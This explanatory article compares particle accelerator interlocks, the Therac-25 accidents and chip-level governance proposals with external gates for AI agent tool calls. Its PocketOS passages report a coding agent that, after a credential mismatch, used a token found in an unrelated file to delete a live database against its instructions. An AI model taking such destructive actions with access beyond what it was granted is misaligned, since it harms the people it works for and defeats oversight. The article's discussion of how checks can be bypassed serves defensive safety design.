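# Interlocks for dangerous AI agent actions: what carries over from particle accelerator safety

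## Particle accelerators, AI agents and the idea of an interlock

An interlock is a device or circuit that makes a hazardous action impossible unless stated conditions hold. The door switch of a microwave oven, for example, prevents the oven from heating while the door is open. Particle accelerators use electric and magnetic fields to drive electrons, protons or other particles to high energy. They depend on interlocks to keep people away from radiation that can kill in minutes. Laboratories have decades of experience building and testing these systems and investigating their failures.

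AI agents seem to pose a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools that act on the world, and some of those tools can delete a company's data, move its money or start its machinery. The question is how much of the accelerator engineers' protection still works when the hazard comes from a software agent instead of a beam, and where the comparison fails.

### Why a beam is dangerous, and why switching it off helps

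The US Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), the order that covers the department's own laboratories, defines an accelerator as a device that deliberately produces a particle beam and can create an area where radiation-protection rules apply.

The beam runs inside a vacuum pipe, so the danger to a person in the tunnel comes mostly from the radiation produced when particles strike a magnet, a pipe wall or a target. These collisions release photons, neutrons and, at high energies, muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Engineers call this instantaneous output "prompt radiation", the term used in the *Radiation Safety Systems Technical Basis Document* (2023), a manual from SLAC, a large electron laboratory in California.

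Prompt radiation exists only while the beam or its power source is on. The power source counts because the radio-frequency cavities that accelerate the particles can pull stray electrons off their own metal walls and so make X-rays with no beam at all. Queralt (2024), in *Radiation safety*, gives a figure of up to 14 millisieverts per hour for cavities at ALBA, a synchrotron near Barcelona, running at a fifth of full power. (The sievert measures dose weighted for biological harm. A US radiation worker may receive 50 millisieverts in a year.)

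With a beam the numbers are much worse. A Fermilab textbook, from the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, gives a rule of thumb for electrons above 100 million electronvolts that strike a thick target of heavy metal. To the side of the target, the dose rate is roughly

dose rate ≈ 50 × P / r²

in grays per hour, where P is the beam power in kilowatts and r the distance in metres. (The gray measures absorbed energy; for photons it equals the sievert.) A one-kilowatt beam therefore delivers about 50 grays per hour at one metre. A whole-body dose of around 4 grays kills about half of the people who receive it and get no treatment, and a person standing there would reach that in five minutes. Research beams can be far stronger. Rokni (2014), in *Personnel Protection Systems for Particle Accelerators*, describes a 500-kilowatt electron beam at SLAC that burned through a copper block.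 By the same arithmetic the dose beside such a beam is about 7 grays per second. Straight ahead of the target the rate is higher still, within a narrow cone.

Jefferson Lab's *Protection from Ionizing Radiation*, the rules of an electron laboratory in Virginia, distinguishes prompt radiation, which stops when someone turns the machine off, from induced radioactivity, which continues because the beam has made some of the surrounding metal radioactive. Queralt notes that in stainless steel from an electron accelerator, only cobalt-60 still matters after a year, but it takes 5.27 years to lose half its activity. Laboratories deal with this residual radiation through surveys, work permits and waiting, and SLAC states that its personnel interlocks do not protect against it.

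### Four kinds of protection

The simplest protection is shielding, which puts concrete, iron or lead between the beam and the people outside. It needs no power or attention. SLAC designs its shielding to limit the dose rate to 5 microsieverts per hour in continuously occupied areas during normal running, and to 250 millisieverts per hour if the protection systems fail completely. At the second rate, a worker would reach the yearly limit in twelve minutes. Shielding therefore keeps a failure from killing anyone quickly, but something else still has to turn the beam off.

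Access control keeps people away from radiation with doors, locks, keys, warning lights and circuits that cut the beam when a door opens. Together, these are usually called the personnel protection system, or PPS. SLAC requires stronger barriers where the dose rate inside is higher. Ropes and signs are enough up to 1 millisievert per hour, areas between 1 and 50 millisieverts per hour need locked or interlocked barriers, and areas above 50 need barriers with both a lock and an interlock.

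Radiation control, by contrast, keeps radiation away from people. Rokni counts shielding as its passive part. The active part is instruments that measure the beam current, the beam losses and the radiation outside the walls, and shut off the beam when a reading exceeds its limit. Many accelerators need these instruments because they do not have enough shielding to absorb the full beam at every point along its path.

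Rokni points out that the two systems also fail differently. A failed door interlock can let a person walk into lethal radiation while the machine runs as intended, whereas a failed beam-loss detector has no effect until the beam also strays.

A mishap at Brookhaven National Laboratory in May 2012 shows the second kind of trouble. Operators were tuning the electron injector of a new light source, NSLS-II, at 100 million electronvolts, although the safety planning had assumed 200. One of them accidentally entered an out-of-range current for a bending magnet. The beam bent four times as far as intended and missed the shield wall downstream. Radiation monitors sounded alarms, but they were not connected to a system that could shut off the beam. The operators tried to diagnose the alarms by cycling the magnet to full power several times, which set off more of them. Nobody was hurt, but an interlock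 on those monitors would have shut off the beam at the first alarm.

Machine protection, by contrast, is meant to stop the beam from damaging the accelerator. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Large Research Instruments* (Schmidt) describes the system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where several tens of thousands of interlock signals can prevent operation and some failures require a response within microseconds. Its designers also have to preserve running time, so they want it to act only when something has gone wrong. The collider's machine protection is strictly separate from the interlocks that protect people, although it receives a signal from the access system.

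US practice for protecting people at accelerators is based on two documents: standard N43.1 of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), on accelerator design and operation, and Report 88 of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, on alarms and access control. SLAC and Fermilab's *FRCM Chapter 10* (2017) both list them as guidance. The Department of Energy does not make any industry standard a required method. According to the Health Physics Society, which publishes N43.1, ANSI administratively withdrew the standard in November 2021, but Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Radiation Safety Standard* (2026) still applies it to accelerator radiation.

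### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as requests. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool takes. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a command, write data or move equipment. The software carries out the request, often by sending a message to an outside service with a stored credential. The service acts, the software returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces its next call.

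*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and places permission gates and sandboxes at the acting stage. That is a sensible place for them because until then a mistake is only text, and the model can reach a database only through software that somebody else controls.

In an accident on 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential did not match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted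 the live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and cites PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the same request deleted the backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had only hidden the backups from view, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway's programming interface had checked that the token was valid and then run the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same database through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

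### What makes an action high-consequence

Most tool calls read a file or run a test, and an error in one does little harm. A high-consequence action is one that would do severe harm, that nobody could fully undo, and that takes effect before a person could notice and step in. One example is deleting a production database, the live store behind a running service. Another is sending a large payment, since the sender may get the money back only if the recipient still has it and the banks cooperate. A third is energising equipment near people, which can injure someone in a fraction of a second, and no later command can reverse the injury. Accelerator laboratories already use interlocks for that last case. In 1996 the PPS at SLAC also cut power to magnets with uncovered terminals at 50 volts or more before it let anyone into the tunnel.

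Severity, reversibility and speed all depend on the setting as well as the command. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The same request a week later would have started a countdown that anyone with access to the account could cancel. The harm would no longer have been instant or final, though it would have been just as severe if nobody noticed. Such a change is often the easiest improvement an engineer can make, because it takes an action out of the dangerous class without anyone having to judge whether a particular request is a good idea.

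### An instruction, a check and a gate

Someone who wants to prevent such an action can intervene at three points, and they differ a great deal in strength.

An instruction to the model is text in its input, such as a sentence forbidding destructive commands. It makes the forbidden output less likely but has no effect once the model has produced that output. For example, the PocketOS agent was instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked, as Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026).

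A check inside the agent's software is program code that might hold certain commands until a person approves them, or refuse any tool missing from a list. It works whatever the model outputs, but it covers only the calls it can intercept and recognise. The PocketOS deletion was an ordinary web request from the command line, so a check that covered only dedicated database tools would have let it through. The check also shares a computer, and often files and credentials, with the agent it limits.

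An action gate is a component outside the agent that must allow a tool call before the call takes effect. It may sit at the service that receives the call or on the only path to that service. Railway's interface checked only that the request carried a valid token. This identified the caller but did not establish whether that caller should be deleting this database. The token gave access to the entire account, though Abdelwahab concedes that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. The later 48-hour delay is also outside the agent, but it is strictly a buffer rather than a gate, because the service still accepts the call.

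Safety engineers rank hazard controls in an order that fits these options fairly well. In Queralt's version, eliminating the hazard ranks first and substituting something milder ranks second, followed by engineering controls such as shielding and interlocks, then procedures, training and signs, and finally protective clothing. Engineering controls rank above procedures because they work regardless of what the operator knows. In this ranking, an instruction to a model belongs with signs, and a gate can belong with interlocks if the agent has no way around it.

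### Three conditions behind a beam interlock

SLAC's PPS is meant to keep the radiation off while people may be inside, make sure nobody remains inside before it is turned back on, and keep people out while it is on. A fairly small set of switches, locks and procedures can do this because the beam meets three conditions.

First, instruments can sense the hazard. A switch detects an open door, a power supply signals that it is off, and a detector outside the wall trips at a preset dose rate, typically 0.1 or 1 millisievert per hour at SLAC. These devices work without information about why the beam is on or what the operator intended. Second, the source of the hazard can be switched off. At ALBA, the interlock stops the whole electron storage ring by switching off the radio-frequency amplifiers and the bending-magnet power supplies, and the prompt radiation stops with it. Third, the boundary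 can be closed. An accelerator enclosure has a known number of doors, and SLAC allows no barrier opening larger than eight inches by eight inches.

An agent meets each condition only in part. Tool calls are easy to record, but the danger often lies in what a call refers to. The PocketOS request named its target by a string of letters and digits that didn't show the database was live. Stopping an agent or revoking its token takes moments but doesn't undo deletions or payments it has already made, so its past effects are closer to activated steel than to prompt radiation. The boundary is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. The token in that unrelated file gave access to the live system from the practice area, and nobody had listed it as an entry point.

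## How an interlock shuts off a hazard

An interlock has three parts. The sensor reports a condition, such as a closed door. The logic combines the conditions and gives or withholds a permit, a signal that must be continuously present for the hazard to be on. The final element is the device that removes the hazard, such as a block of metal that drops into the beam's path. The protection fails if any part fails.

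### From an opened door to beam-off

In the relay-based PPS that SLAC described in a 1996 safety document, each tunnel door in routine use operates two small switches, called microswitches. Each switch feeds a separate chain of relays through separate wiring. If somebody forces the door with the emergency handle while the beam is running, the switches cut the current to relays in both chains when the door moves. Those relays drop out, which removes the permits to the shut-off devices.

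Mechanical stoppers, which are blocks that absorb the beam, then drop into the beam line. Magnets that serve as stoppers turn off, and contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) cut power to the klystrons, the microwave tubes that drive the acceleration. Losing either relay chain is enough to shut off the beam.

The relays respond in about 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the moving stoppers and contactors can add one or two seconds. In two seconds, a person one metre to the side of a metal target struck by a one-kilowatt beam would receive more than half of a US radiation worker's yearly dose limit. Two seconds beside a 500-kilowatt beam would be fatal. The delay is tolerable because a person at the door still has to walk some distance to reach the beam. Most SLAC tunnel entrances have two doors, and opening the outer one trips the system.

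SLAC has since replaced many of its relays with safety controllers, which are industrial computers built for safety functions. *Safeguarding Large Particle Accelerator Research Facility* (Tao, 2022) puts the added delay at about 150 milliseconds per controller. When a trip passes through several controllers, engineers must check the total delay against the response time they need.

SLAC's policy requires at least two shut-off devices, and most areas have three or four. SLAC normally requires three if the beam can strike the first stopper while people are working downstream, but two are enough if the beam could reach that stopper only after an earlier failure.

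Before an ordinary visit, operators shut the beam down or insert the stoppers rather than using the door switch to turn off the beam. The logic releases a door key only after two separate signals from each stopper confirm that it is in place. Forcing a door has a stronger effect than a planned entry, because it cuts the klystron power as well as inserting the stoppers. Tao describes another backup for the rooms where experimenters use SLAC's X-ray beams. If a stopper there has lost its permit but has not reached its closed position, the system inserts other stoppers upstream.

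### Why the relays stay energised

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds in position against a spring. SLAC's safety relays run on 24 volts and stay energised while the beam is on. If a cable is cut or the power supply fails, the electromagnet releases the contact, the spring moves it and the beam stops, just as it does when a door is open. The designers treated a loss of compressed air to the air-driven devices in the same way.

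This arrangement is called energise-to-run. A simple alarm bell works the opposite way, since someone has to close a circuit to ring it. If the wire breaks, the bell stays silent and nobody finds out until there is a fire. The drawback of energise-to-run is that every blown fuse interrupts the experiment.

It also gives a simple way to combine many conditions. At SLAC, Tao describes a current of 17 milliamperes that runs through a series of radiation and burn-through detectors in one area. Each detector's electronics keep a contact closed while all is well. The current reaches the far end only if every contact is closed, which makes the loop a logical AND:

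permit = C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND Cₙ

where each C is true while its contact is closed. A broken wire counts as false without anyone having to program that case. SLAC calls this the "Secure Loop". A similar "Set Entry" loop carries current only if every radiation source in the area is off, and so shows whether people may go in. Both the beam and the people thus need positive evidence before they can enter.

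The permit for the western third of SLAC's linear accelerator follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The three zones there and the areas downstream must be searched and secured. The radiation and beam-loss monitors must be working and must show the beam where it belongs, and no other safety system may be signaling for a shutdown. The permit then allows operators to close the 600-ampere breakers that feed the 280 amplifiers, but it doesn't turn anything on by itself.

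Energise-to-run does not protect against a contact that sticks closed, because the circuit then looks healthy even when the door is open. SLAC gives this as its example of an unsafe failure and as the reason for having two chains. Such failures seem to be rare. *The Daresbury Personnel Safety System*, by Poole and Ring, describes an English laboratory's relay interlock, which had been running since 1978 and had grown to more than 300 modules of sixteen relays each. By 1989 the staff had found fewer than a dozen relay faults and no sticking contacts. Most of the trouble came from door switches, electric locks and warning signs.

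### Stoppers need protection too

A stopper in the beam line may keep the area beyond it safe only briefly, because the beam can burn through it. Rokni describes the copper block that SLAC's 500-kilowatt beam destroyed, a personnel safety stopper about 76 centimetres long and 10 across. The beam blew out its side after 11 seconds and burned all the way through after 49.

Stoppers therefore have their own sensors. SLAC uses temperature sensors, radiation detectors and burn-through monitors. A burn-through monitor is a pressurised chamber in the beam line that ruptures when the beam hits it, and the drop in pressure trips a switch that shuts down all beams. Tao notes that most of the stoppers in the area where SLAC directs its beams to different destinations cannot withstand the full beam indefinitely, but they provide enough time to turn off the source.

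### Why a trip needs a deliberate reset

If someone opens the door, walks in and lets it swing shut, the microswitches close again. If that alone restored the permits, the beam could return with the person inside.

SLAC prevents this with latches, which are memory circuits that switch off at the first interruption and stay off until an operator resets them. After someone opens an enclosure or presses an emergency button, operators must search the whole area before they can reset anything, because a closed door doesn't show that the area is empty.

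A latch also preserves evidence of a brief fault. A loose contact might open for a few milliseconds, tripping the beam, and then work normally for a week. The dropped latch shows the technician which circuit caused a trip that would otherwise have no visible cause.

### The same chain around an agent

An action gate needs the same three parts. Its sensors have to read both the call that the agent proposes and the state of whatever the call would affect. At PocketOS, a gate would have had to look up which database the request referred to, using a record that the agent could not edit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, ZTAC, that does something like this. It identifies the target before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same target. For machinery, the sensors can be ordinary door and position switches.

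The logic should be a fixed rule. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes two research systems of this kind. Progent compares the name and arguments of every tool call with a written policy, and AgentSpec attaches a condition and a response to each triggering event. A rule for PocketOS might have allowed a storage volume to be deleted only if no live service was using it and a recent backup existed under a separate account. Such a rule always produces the same result from the same facts, so engineers can test it in advance and the agent cannot change the result by arguing. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the rule is limited to the facts available to the gate.

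The final element for a software action is usually a credential that the agent does not have. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP scheme, a separate custodian program keeps the credentials. The user approves a precise description of one operation, and the custodian carries out that operation itself. Another option is to close the network path, so that the database accepts connections only from the gate. For equipment, the final element can be an open contactor, as in an accelerator.

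Energise-to-run carries over as a choice between two designs. A monitor that watches an agent and stops it after spotting a dangerous call is like the alarm bell, because calls go through unchecked if the monitor crashes. If a gate has to admit each call, a crash stops the calls as well. Robots can use a continuous signal in much the same way as a relay. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots and other physical agents, the loss of a regular "heartbeat" message restricts what the robot may do, and the robot keeps its own emergency stop and local limits. (Some machines are not safe just because they have lost power.)

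The reset rule may matter more for agents than for doors, because agents try again after being blocked. If the mismatched credential at PocketOS had counted as a trip, a latch could have suspended the agent's access to destructive operations until a person had looked at the problem. Latching every refusal would be impractical, since agents make harmless mistakes all the time, but high-consequence calls should be rare enough that latching their refusals is manageable.

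A gate can fail under repeated requests, much as a stopper can melt under the beam. Each time the gate refuses an agent, the agent can try again and may find a request that the rule does not cover. If people have to review the refusals, they also get tired. It is better to stop the agent after a few refusals, just as SLAC shuts off the beam instead of leaving it on the copper. The operator should then confirm that the shut-off worked, for example by checking that the service rejects the revoked token.

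### What "hardwired" can mean

People who write about agents use words like "hardwired" and "physical" loosely. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes software for running agents, contrasts advisory rules in the model's input with "physical enforcement". The first layer of this enforcement is a plugin that intercepts tool calls before they run, which is a real improvement on a rule in the prompt but is still software.

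Ranking these controls by who or what can change them is more useful. The table lists them from the easiest to change to the hardest.

| Control | What it stops | What can still change or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Nothing once the model has produced the call | Other text in the model's input, or a new model version |
| Software hook in the agent's framework | Calls that pass through the hook | Anyone who can edit files on that computer, perhaps including the agent |
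| External gateway | Calls on every path it controls | Its administrators, a stolen administrator password, or a path nobody closed |
| Signing device that needs a touch | Signatures made with nobody present | A person who touches it without checking, or a service that accepts unsigned requests |
| One-way data link | All traffic in the blocked direction | Someone who moves a cable or adds another connection |
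| Power contactor | Anything that needs that power supply | A welded contact, a second supply, or a person with tools |

For most software agents, the biggest step is moving from the hook to the gateway. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used agent frameworks. None reliably stopped actions as an operator would expect. Some actions took effect while a person was still deciding whether to allow them. Khan then put a small gate outside the frameworks and required every action to pass through it. The gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if actions cannot bypass it, and Khan used the operating system to enforce this for network traffic.

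A signing device holds a cryptographic key in its own hardware and produces a signature only when someone touches it. A program that has taken over the whole computer still cannot touch the device. SLAC has used the same idea for decades. An operator could send safety commands to remote PPS equipment from a touch screen, but a command worked only if the operator pressed a hardware button at the same moment. The laboratory wanted the button because a bug in the general control software might otherwise have operated a door lock by accident. But a touch proves little more than that someone was there. If a compromised computer displays a harmless payment and sends the device a different one, the person will approve the wrong payment unless the device has its own screen.

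A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. An agent could use one to read the temperatures in a factory without being able to send commands back. Because the link blocks all commands, nobody has to specify which ones are dangerous.

Devices lower in the table are less able to distinguish between actions. A hook inside the agent's software can distinguish a refund from a deletion. A network filter may detect only an encrypted request to a familiar address, and a contactor cannot distinguish between actions at all. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar trade-off: controls on browser requests or whole processes cover routes that checks on tool calls may miss, but their precision depends on how well the policy translates into those requests and processes. A sensible design therefore uses a gateway to check individual calls and keeps the less selective devices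 for actions that an agent never needs, or needs only with a person present.

The ranking also applies to the whole chain. If the agent can edit the program that closes a contactor, the contactor is no better than a software hook. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends putting equipment limits in firmware or the control layer where possible, so that a forbidden request fails before it reaches the hardware.

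### Proposals for interlocks on AI chips

Some researchers want to put interlocks on AI chips themselves. The best-known proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data and instructions would pass through the secure processor, which could block any that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Changing the rules would require signatures from a set number of parties. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and permanently disable the chip.

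*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses "interlock" for a component on the only data path into the chip. Designers who put an interlock there need not trust the chip's internal workings, but it has to keep up with the data. An interlock between Nvidia's H100 chip and its memory would have to handle about 3 terabytes per second. The link to the wider network carries about 128 gigabytes per second, which helps to explain Petrie and Aarne's interest in rebuilding the network card as the interlock.

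Their comparison of ways to build FlexHEG resembles the table above. Users can easily replace ordinary software. Firmware is harder to replace because the chip can check for the manufacturer's signature, but a physical attack can sometimes defeat that check. An attacker might detach hardware added after manufacture. Circuits inside the chip are the most secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They also think a national government could probably break into the best enclosures available today.

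Other proposals focus on the permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides chip licensing into licences, meters and "throttling actions", which correspond closely to permits, sensors and final elements. In the design from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a signed licence gives one chip a certain number of clock cycles, and the chip counts them and halts when they run out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits in each chip, each of which would block essential operations without an up-to-date authorisation.

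These are energise-to-run designs, but they act much more slowly than a relay, which loses its permit in milliseconds. Petrie and colleagues suggest a required update every three months as an example, and a chip on that schedule could run for up to three months after the authorities had decided to stop it. They note that shorter intervals would burden operators more, and suggest using data diodes to deliver frequent licences without letting data out.

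None of this is ready to install. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. Even finished on-chip metering would do a different job from an action gate. It could limit a model's computing or stop the model altogether, but it would have little basis for judging whether a particular database should be deleted. Its nearest equivalent at SLAC is the contactor on the klystron power.

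### A proposal for hardware-verified authority

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes hardware checks on individual actions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Das, the sole author, is an independent inventor with patents pending. The draft expires on 13 March 2027 unless Das renews it.

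Under the proposal, an agent's request has no effect until it has passed two checks. A protected environment, such as a secure area of a processor, tests the request against policy and, if it passes, issues an authorisation for that exact action. The component that would carry out the action checks the authorisation again immediately before acting. An approval for a refund of 50 dollars would not work for 5,000, or for a different recipient. A timeout or a network failure counts as a refusal, which follows the energise-to-run principle. Like a latch, the system should also store a refusal where needed to prevent an unauthorised retry.

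Das's published code passes all 58 of its tests, and the two checks take a median of about 0.4 milliseconds. But it is Python running on an ordinary computer, and Das states that it provides no hardware isolation, so it would rank with the external gateways at best in the table above. Das also concedes that a software library cannot prove that it covers every path to an action. For example, an agent that cannot use a payment tool might still reach the same payment page through a browser.

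### Reacting in time

A door interlock can cut the beam two seconds after the door opens and still prevent nearly all of the harm, because radiation dose builds up over time. But an agent can complete a deletion or a payment in a single request, so detecting it afterwards is too late to stop it. Energise-to-run, the series of conditions and the latched reset all work for agents, but the gate has to apply them before it admits the call.

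The final element is harder to carry over to AI agents. Cutting the power to an accelerator's radiation sources ends the prompt radiation, but cutting the power to an agent's own computer would leave any other copies of its credential usable. It also wouldn't stop a payment the agent may already have scheduled or a job it may have started on another company's servers.

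## Keeping the interlock separate from the system it guards

SLAC's 1996 safety document barred the control computer from performing any logic for the personnel protection system (PPS), even though an accelerator's control computer already receives most of the signals that an interlock needs. Programming it to refuse the beam whenever a door is open would save the cost of a second set of wires.

### The rule for the control computer

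SLAC's reason was that it lacked adequate configuration control over the computer's hardware and software. Configuration control means nobody changes a part or a line of code without approval, a record and a new test. Accelerator physicists often change control programs to improve the beam. SLAC also described its control system as open and without redundancy.

The rule left the computer two jobs. It could display the state of the PPS, although any alarm that an operator had to act on for safety also needed a light or a sound that did not come from software. It could also pass on an operator's command, provided that a separate hardwired signal arrived in parallel:

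command accepted = computer request AND hardwired enable

The hardware button beside SLAC's touch screens supplied the second signal. Even the two signals together did not override the relay logic. SLAC also kept the logic in locked racks and ran most of the cables through armour or conduit to prevent accidental changes to the system.

### Layers of safety controllers

SLAC kept this separation when it moved from relays to programmable controllers. Tao counts more than 50 sets of redundant safety controllers and more than 20 access controllers along the four-kilometre accelerator. The access controllers handle searches, keys, door locks and warnings, while the safety controllers give or withhold the permits for the radiation sources.

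SLAC's general control network uses EPICS, a software package common at accelerators. The safety controllers connect to this network only through the access controllers. Tao calls this an air gap, although a true air gap has no connection, and here status information and some requests still cross.

In *LCLS Personnel Protection System Architecture*, Bong and Carrone describe the bridge at SLAC's X-ray laser, LCLS. An operator's command travels over the network to the access controller, which discards it unless a hardwired enable also arrives from the control room. The access controller then sends any control signal needed for safe operation to the safety controllers over its own wire. In the other direction, the safety controllers send their status over a small dedicated network. Their programs can't be changed through that network, only through a serial cable that staff disconnect while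 the system is in service. If a controller's program changes, the controller switches all its outputs to the safe state.

If a fault in the access controller unlocks a door while the beam is on, someone could open the door. The safety controllers would then shut off the beam, because the door switches connect to them. Bong and Carrone say the isolation guarantees the safety functions even when the control system is not fully working.

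### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a small electron accelerator that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made for cancer treatment in the 1980s, shows what can happen without this separation. The patient was supposed to be in the beam, so its interlocks, unlike a PPS, were meant to guard against the wrong beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, with only eleven of the machines in use.

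The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL relied more on software for protection in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

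The machine could treat patients with X-rays or electrons. It made X-rays by firing a strong electron beam at a metal target, which converted part of the beam's energy. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam and spread it over the treatment area with magnets. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The danger was firing the strong beam with no target in the way.

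On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. The program had already begun setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it checked for edits only during the first part of that time, so it missed the correction. Another task running at the same time read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. This fault is a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the exact timing of tasks that run side by side. The hospital's physicist later had to practise typing fast enough to reproduce the fault.

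The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads, or 1.8 grays. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated in an area of about a centimetre. The console showed an unexplained "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died on 1 May.

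The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. During setup, one routine repeatedly added one to a counter, and a separate task checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold at most 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the task skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes. Leveson and Turner report that the patient could have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The setup software could disable its own interlock because the two shared that byte of memory.

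The Therac-20 had the same bug that caused the Tyler deaths but had injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy school in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on the school's Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week when new students arrived. Some of the students' unusual edits to the settings triggered the bug, but the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on each time.

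AECL's first remedy for the Tyler fault was to have hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. After pressure from regulators and hospitals, the company added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. An AECL manager said the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would also have prevented the Yakima overdose, had they been installed. The single-pulse circuit is valuable because it can stop an overdose caused by a bug that nobody has found.

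Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also blame AECL's weak procedures for following up reports of injuries and its trust in unrealistic risk figures. After an earlier overdose, AECL had modified some switches and told hospitals that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later said that because of this claim, they had not suspected the machine when an earlier patient there developed burns.

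### When the safety controller is also a computer

SLAC's safety controllers also run software, so why should they be more trustworthy than the Therac-25? The question applies well beyond SLAC, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, her retrospective thirty years after the accidents.

Accelerator engineers once had strong doubts about programmable controllers. Parry (1993), in *Programmable Electronic Safety Systems*, wrote that most were unsuitable for safety work and that no generally accepted standard existed for judging software reliability. Relays, by contrast, were 98 per cent fail-safe. Parry also counted the inflexibility of relays as an advantage, because people often introduce errors when they change a system without properly testing or documenting the change.

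Much of this criticism does not apply to the controllers at SLAC. They are certified for safety use, and Tao describes how international standards such as IEC 61508 have since set requirements for safety functions and their reliability. They also do a narrow job, which makes their programs easier to check. At LCLS, engineers build each program by connecting ready-made blocks from a fixed set. Two engineers program the two redundant controllers separately, and staff test the programs on a bench before installing them. By contrast, one person wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language over several years, reusing code from an older machine, and AECL did little testing of the software separately from the hardware.

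Safety controllers can also detect some of their own faults. At LCLS, each controller sends a different pattern of timed electrical pulses through each of its door-switch circuits. If two wires touch, the wrong pattern arrives and the controller goes to its safe state. Parry saw frequent automatic testing as a major benefit of electronic systems, since engineers typically tested relay systems by hand every six months. Restricting changes to the software matters as much as the software's quality, because a certified program offers little assurance once somebody has edited it without retesting.

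A drawback of this approach is that, in the worst case Tao describes, fifteen safety controllers have to work correctly for one emergency-stop button to shut off every radiation source at SLAC. Tao doubts that such a long chain can meet the usual reliability target for emergency stops, and prefers to solve this by also connecting the button to SLAC's beam containment system, which shuts off the beam by different means.

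An action gate for AI agents will nearly always be software. Experience with accelerators suggests keeping it small, giving it one job and making it hard to change. A gate that uses a second language model to judge every call loses much of the benefit of this design, because nobody can test the model's answer to every possible request.

### The PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS accident of April 2026, the agent had everything it needed to delete the live database. Crane wrote the company's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing.

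In an explanation written afterwards, which Crane quotes, the agent cited a rule against guessing and a rule against destructive commands that mentioned only "git commands". Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A person would probably have understood that the rule was meant to cover such deletions too, but its wording left the model to infer this. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's later account may not match what caused the action.

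The agent could reach a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains. Crane says that nothing warned the company the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says project tokens can be limited to one environment. But these options only limit which part of an account a token covers. None restricts a token to changing domains, so Crane's complaint has some merit.

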